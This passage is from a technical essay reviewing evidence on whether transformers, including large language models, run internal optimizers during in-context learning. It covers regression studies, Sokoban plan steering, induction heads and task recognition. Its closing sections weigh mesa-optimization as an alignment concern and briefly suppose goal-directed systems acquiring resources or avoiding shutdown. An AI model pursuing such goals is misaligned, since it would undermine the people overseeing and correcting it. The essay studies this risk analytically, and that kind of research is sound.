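| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain these results. The plan representations clearly influence what the agent does. But Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route and not its goal, which was still to put every box on a target. They also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so it worked more like an added wall than a new starting point.

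In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the weights that extend such plans in a similar network. These weights pass a planned move on to neighboring squares, building a route one square at a time. Multiplying them by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This is analogous to changing an optimizer's step because it strengthens the planning process without changing its goal. The result covers only one level, so it doesn't show how reliably the edit works.

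The same analysis suggests a more direct test of redirecting the search. Some of the network's channels mainly represent where the targets are, and the network builds plans backward from those squares. Researchers could move a target in these channels while leaving the visible board unchanged, then check whether the agent pushes a box to the new square. Success would show that the planner can work toward a different target square, but not that it could pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the walls.

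## Whether large language models contain such optimizers

The networks researchers have reverse-engineered so far were small and trained on numerical problems or games. A language model trained on ordinary text may or may not do anything similar when given examples. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues limited their claim to regression problems. In later work on next-token prediction, they hypothesized more broadly that transformers perform so well because their architecture favors internal optimizers.

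Others have claimed outright that language models learn in context by gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents this as one of two main theories of in-context learning, but the experiments it cites use regression tasks. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) object that both theories describe stylized models.

### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

The best-known argument for the claim comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* It starts with the ordinary training of a linear layer with weights W₀. Gradient descent adds Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the eᵢ are error signals scaled by the learning rate. For a new input x, the trained layer's output is

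(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The last sum is linear attention with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument backward. If you drop the softmax from an attention layer, its output for a query vector q is

W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q,

where W₀ now comes from the text of the question itself and i runs over the tokens of the prompt's examples. They call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, as if the model had trained itself further on the examples.

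The algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention layer, even one with random weights. Whatever the values are, adding Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W is a gradient step on the loss −Σᵢ vᵢ·Wkᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction is much more informative because its values are the prediction errors on the examples, and each additional layer reduces them. Chlon and Huang derive an exact version of the rewriting for softmax attention, with step sizes that depend on the query. This removes an approximation but doesn't make the rewriting any more informative about what a model has learned.

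*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. With suitable weights, attention can add up the answers in proportion to their scores, much like the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text-classification datasets. They compared the effect of putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with that of fine-tuning on the same examples. To make the comparison as close as possible, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example in the order of the prompt.

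| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also gets right | 86% | 89% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the question | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 for random attention |

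The first row is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks on three of the six datasets, because in-context learning got about 90% or more of all the questions in them right. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, in-context learning with the smaller model got 92% of fine-tuning's corrections right, but it also got 93% of the whole validation set right. Fine-tuning got only 74% of that set right, so the two procedures were far from equivalent. The other similarities are above their baselines but low.

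As further support, Dai and colleagues added a form of momentum, a decaying sum of past values, to attention. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% in a 350-million-parameter model. But the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which they acknowledge is known to help language models anyway.

### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure in the table. Dai and colleagues had normalized the attention outputs before computing the changes. Let z be a layer's output without any examples, and suppose in-context learning and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, r and r′, each of length √3|z|. The true similarity of the changes is zero. Both new outputs have length 2|z|, so after normalization the changes point along r − z and r′ − z.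 These share the part −z, and their cosine is

|z|²/(2|z|·2|z|) = 1/4.

That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. In real models, the size of the artifact depends on how large the changes are. Without the normalization, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn in context. The table shows their results averaged over five datasets. The second row compares changes in attention scores, a stricter measure than comparing the scores themselves.

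| Similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalization trained | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first row removes most of the support for implicit fine-tuning, because the similarity can arise without in-context learning. The second row is more mixed, since the trained model scores higher on average but the untrained one matches or beats it on two of the five datasets.

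In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how information flows between layers. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning each layer's update depends on gradients from later layers. Deutch and colleagues call this mismatch layer causality. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning that computes a separate prediction and loss at each layer and updates that layer alone. Its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17 for attention outputs, compared with 0.10 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.34 for attention scores, compared with 0.27. All of these similarities are low, and the variant also takes much larger steps, which may explain part of the gain.

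These objections apply to the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of *the language model itself*. Deutch and colleagues point out that in the regression papers, gradient descent means updating a small, usually linear model that exists only in the activations. A language model could run such an optimizer without resembling a fine-tuned version of itself.

### Example order and hand-built weights

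Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against both versions. Their most general argument is that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed considerably.

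Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on the order of the examples if it processes them one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' version did. But Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order.

Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out exact batch gradient descent, but not a transformer that applies gradient steps under a causal mask, because the mask makes even plain gradient steps depend on order. Suppose two examples both have input 1, with outputs 1 and 0, and the query is also 1. All predictions start at 0, and each layer adds half of the summed errors, with the mask hiding later examples from earlier positions. After one layer, the query's prediction is 0.5 in either order. If the output 1 comes first, the predictions at both examples' positions are also 0.5, so their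 errors of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel and the second layer leaves the query's prediction unchanged. If the output 0 comes first, the prediction at its position is correctly 0, so the only remaining error is 0.5 at the other position, and the second layer raises the query's prediction to 0.75.

Shen and colleagues also compared von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built weights with LLaMA's. Scaled up to LLaMA's size, the hand-built query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's contain far fewer values near zero. This difference is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill the hand-built matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what they compute. Shen and colleagues also observed that GPT-J, another language model, kept its in-context ability late in training while its weights continued to change. This observation has a similar problem,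 since many different weights can implement the same algorithm.

The more serious gap is that researchers train the regression networks directly on the skill they later test, whereas language models acquire it as a side effect of predicting text. The regression networks' prompts are also always lists of inputs and outputs from one family of tasks. Suitable weights exist, and targeted training finds them, but training on text might not find them.

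Shen and colleagues then compared the outputs of fine-tuning and in-context learning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples, updating either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the construction stores its starting model. They measured how much the ten most probable tokens overlapped. In their main comparison, on news topics, fine-tuning and in-context learning overlapped less than two in-context runs with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on news topics and needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what in-context learning achieves with a few. With GPT-2, however, Chlon and Huang found that fine-tuning saved at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than putting the same data in the context.

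Together, these results make equivalence with fine-tuning very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about whether an internal optimizer exists, because one value matrix is only a guess at where the optimizer's model might be, and Shen and colleagues could not search the alternatives.

### Comparisons with simple classifiers

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, replaced the fine-tuned language model with two much simpler learners: logistic regression, fitted by a gradient-based method, and nearest-neighbor classification, which predicts the most common label among the most similar examples. They compared both with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six text-classification datasets, giving every method the same examples. For each question, they chose the examples whose sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) were closest to the question's.

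The table gives accuracy with 20 examples. Its last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbors | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
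| SemEval-2019 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| AuTexTification | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

Two accurate classifiers often agree even if they work differently. On AG News, which has four topics, two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would have a kappa of about 0.72 if the topics were equally common. The observed kappa of 0.86 is higher, so the methods share some errors, but most of the agreement comes from both being right.

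The language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbors than with logistic regression, and Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbors. The experiment's design makes the result hard to interpret. The prompt contained only the nearest examples, so their unweighted nearest-neighbor method was a majority vote over the labels in the prompt, and a language model might favor the most frequent label for many reasons. A single gradient step from zero weights also predicts a sum of the examples' outputs weighted by their similarity to the query, which is close to a weighted nearest-neighbor vote. Both classifiers worked on sentence embeddings, while an internal optimizer would work on the model's own features. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear gradient-based classifier might match better.

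More usefully, they also found that agreement was higher on datasets where human annotators judged more of the examples relevant to the question. The correlation was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini with 20 examples, though six datasets are too few to be confident in that figure. When the examples were less relevant, the language models often stayed accurate while the classifiers did not. This happened on SST-2, presumably because the language models could already judge movie reviews.

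When researchers read a prediction from every layer of a language model, they find that the predictions gradually improve with depth, which some people see as a hint of iteration. Blaine, who runs the group AI Safety Tokyo, doubts that this indicates repeated updates to one estimate. Any deep network computes more useful features in later layers, so readouts trained separately for each layer would improve with depth even without such updates. A single readout that worked at every layer would be better evidence.

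### Induction heads, function vectors and task recognition

An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If the text has contained "A B" and reaches "A" again, the head predicts "B". Looser versions match tokens with related meanings, so they could copy a label from a similar example. Olsson and colleagues (2022), who described these heads in language models, relied mainly on timing to argue that the heads help models use earlier text. The heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text. In small models, removing the heads also removed much of this ability.

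This account overlaps with the gradient descent account. A LessWrong post on von Oswald and colleagues' first paper explains that an induction head can be understood as a single gradient step, because one layer joins each token to the one before it and the next layer sums outputs weighted by similarity. Unlike an induction head, which copies once, an optimizer uses later layers to compute and correct the remaining errors.

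The function-vector account holds that the model compresses the examples into one vector that identifies the task, and that later layers use this vector to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues proposed versions of it in 2023. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide strong causal evidence for it in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts containing examples of a factual relation. They then corrupted a prompt so that its examples no longer agreed on one relation, and replaced part of the resulting activations with those from the intact prompt. Replacing a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while replacing all the other dimensions restored none. Inserting the activations for a different relation shifted the model's answers toward that relation. Random subspaces of the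 same size had little effect.

Tang and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole circuit, and they warn that this kind of intervention can steer a model through directions it doesn't normally use. The result also shows where the task information is without showing how the model computes it. The vector could be the fitted weights of an internal optimizer, and in their theory Tang and colleagues treat it as the solution of a small ridge regression.

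According to the third account, the model recognizes the task. Xie and colleagues (2021) described in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks learned in pretraining, in which the examples show which task applies. The best-known evidence comes from Min and colleagues (2022), who found that examples help even with random labels. Chlon and Huang explain why. If a model sees no examples, it might give "positive" and "negative" a probability of 1% each, because nothing in the prompt indicates that it should answer with a label. Randomly labeled examples can raise both to 50%. This reduces the log loss by log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits per answer, even though the examples give no information about which label is correct.

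*Learning without training* (2025) traces a broader version of this view to Reynolds and McDonell, who argued in 2021 that examples mainly help a model retrieve abilities it already has. Results with random labels show that retrieval contributes, but not that it is the whole effect, since they don't explain the extra accuracy from correct labels.

### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each account predicts if it is the only mechanism. It leaves out function vectors because either fitting or recognition could produce them.

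| Prompt | Optimizer fitting the examples | Induction heads | Task recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | accuracy near chance among the labels | accuracy near chance among the labels | most of the benefit remains |
| Arbitrary rule absent from training | steady improvement with more examples | improvement only near the examples | little improvement |
| Query unlike any example | extends the fitted rule | copies a poor match | applies the known rule |
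| Extra copies of an example the model already predicts | almost no effect | more weight on that example's label | almost no effect |

A real model may combine all of these, so the most informative tests would use tasks it can't have seen, such as an invented rule with meaningless labels. Even then, improvement alone would not show that the model contains an optimizer. Researchers would also need to show that the activations encode errors on the examples and that successive layers reduce those errors.

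Some evidence doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones do, as is also true of people. Zhou and colleagues infer that the models use an error-driven process like gradient descent. But a Bayesian learner also changes its beliefs more after surprising evidence, so the finding mainly counts against simple copying and voting as explanations.

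### Why regression results don't carry over to text

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critical post on LessWrong, lists what a language model would have to do to run gradient descent this way: represent a small model and a loss in its activations, update that model layer by layer, apply it to the question and turn the result into text. Much of this is simpler in regression, because inputs and outputs are already vectors and subtraction gives the error.

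With text, even the error is harder to compute. Let h be the vector from which the model predicts a token, let u_v be the output vector of each token v in the vocabulary, and let p_v be its predicted probability. For the standard training loss, the negative gradient with respect to h is

u_y − Σ_v p_v u_v,

where y is the correct token. An optimizer reducing this loss would need the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens at every example, in the middle of the network, whereas a transformer normally computes them only at the very end. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their layer-by-layer variant. A network could avoid it by minimizing squared distances between token vectors instead, but nobody has shown that language models do.

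The small number of examples is a bigger obstacle. For noise-free regression with standard normal inputs and weights, n examples in d dimensions remove a fraction n/d of the squared error. Eight examples in LLaMA-7B's 4,096 dimensions would remove 0.2%. Even in a space as small as Tang and colleagues' 70 dimensions, they would remove only about 11%. Language models often do well with eight examples or fewer, so most of the information they use must come from pretraining.

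An internal optimizer could use knowledge from pretraining through its starting point or a preconditioner that favors a few directions. But the stronger this prior knowledge is, the less the optimizer has to learn from the examples and the more its behavior resembles task recognition. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and then asks about Germany, no method could work out "Berlin" from the example, so the model must already know the answer and use the example only to identify which fact to give. Recall can't help in Garg and colleagues' regression task, because each prompt uses a new, randomly drawn function.

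### Whether fixed gradient steps count as optimization

Even for the regression networks, where the mechanism is much clearer, people disagree about whether to call them mesa-optimizers. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must search over options and score them with an explicitly represented objective. The LessWrong post records the two extremes of the debate. The researcher known as davidad called the first results of von Oswald and colleagues "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The blogger nostalgebraist replied that calling such a network an optimizer is vacuous.

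The argument for calling the trained layers optimizers is that they perform gradient descent, which is an optimization algorithm, on an identifiable loss that differs from the one used to train the network. People generally call the loop that trains an ordinary neural network an optimizer without asking whether it could accept a different objective. Requiring an optimizer to seek power or plan actions would exclude that loop too.

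The objection is that the regression networks take a gradient step only by applying a fixed formula. They multiply errors by inputs and add the results, which happens to equal the gradient of squared error. A more general program could accept any function, compute its gradient and move downhill, but these networks have no setting that would switch them to absolute error. If a fixed formula is enough to make a program an optimizer, then every program is one, because one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

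The charge of vacuity goes too far, because the gradient-descent description correctly predicted that smaller updates would keep repeated layers from diverging, whereas an invented function of that kind predicts nothing new. The objection is stronger if Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer is read strictly. The networks compute errors, but no layer scores alternative solutions and keeps the better one, so on that reading they run an optimization algorithm without being mesa-optimizers.

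Some participants in the debate proposed settling the matter by testing whether the process can be redirected, but redirectability comes in degrees. A network might switch between minimizing squared, absolute and maximum error depending on the prompt, or a researcher might be able to switch it by changing one parameter. With larger changes, the researcher would at some point be replacing the circuit instead of redirecting it, and there may be no sharp boundary between the two.

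### Fitting a predictor and pursuing a goal

Much of the alignment concern is about systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, since acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown helps with many goals about the world. The objective in the regression networks only measures how well a linear model fits the numbers in a prompt, and reducing it does not require influencing the world. Critics in the forum debate therefore argued that the results have little bearing on this concern, whether or not the networks are called optimizers. They said that most functions are safe to minimize and that the danger depends on which one a system has.

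The best argument that large language models contain such optimizers is that training could plausibly produce them. The regression networks show that training can produce an internal optimization algorithm, which answers the general objection from skeptics of mesa-optimization that such an algorithm would be too complicated or too inefficient compared with a collection of rules of thumb. The networks also suggest an easy way for one to develop. One attention layer is already close to a gradient step, and if that step improves predictions, training will reinforce it before any other layer contributes. A multi-step optimizer can then develop one layer at a time.

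That argument applies only weakly to goal-directed systems. Attention can easily implement gradient descent on squared error because the gradient consists of products and sums that attention computes anyway. Predicting and comparing the consequences of actions has no similarly simple implementation, and the regression results don't show that training favors objectives that depend on those consequences. The Sokoban agent that builds and follows plans is more relevant, although its goal was the one its designers rewarded.
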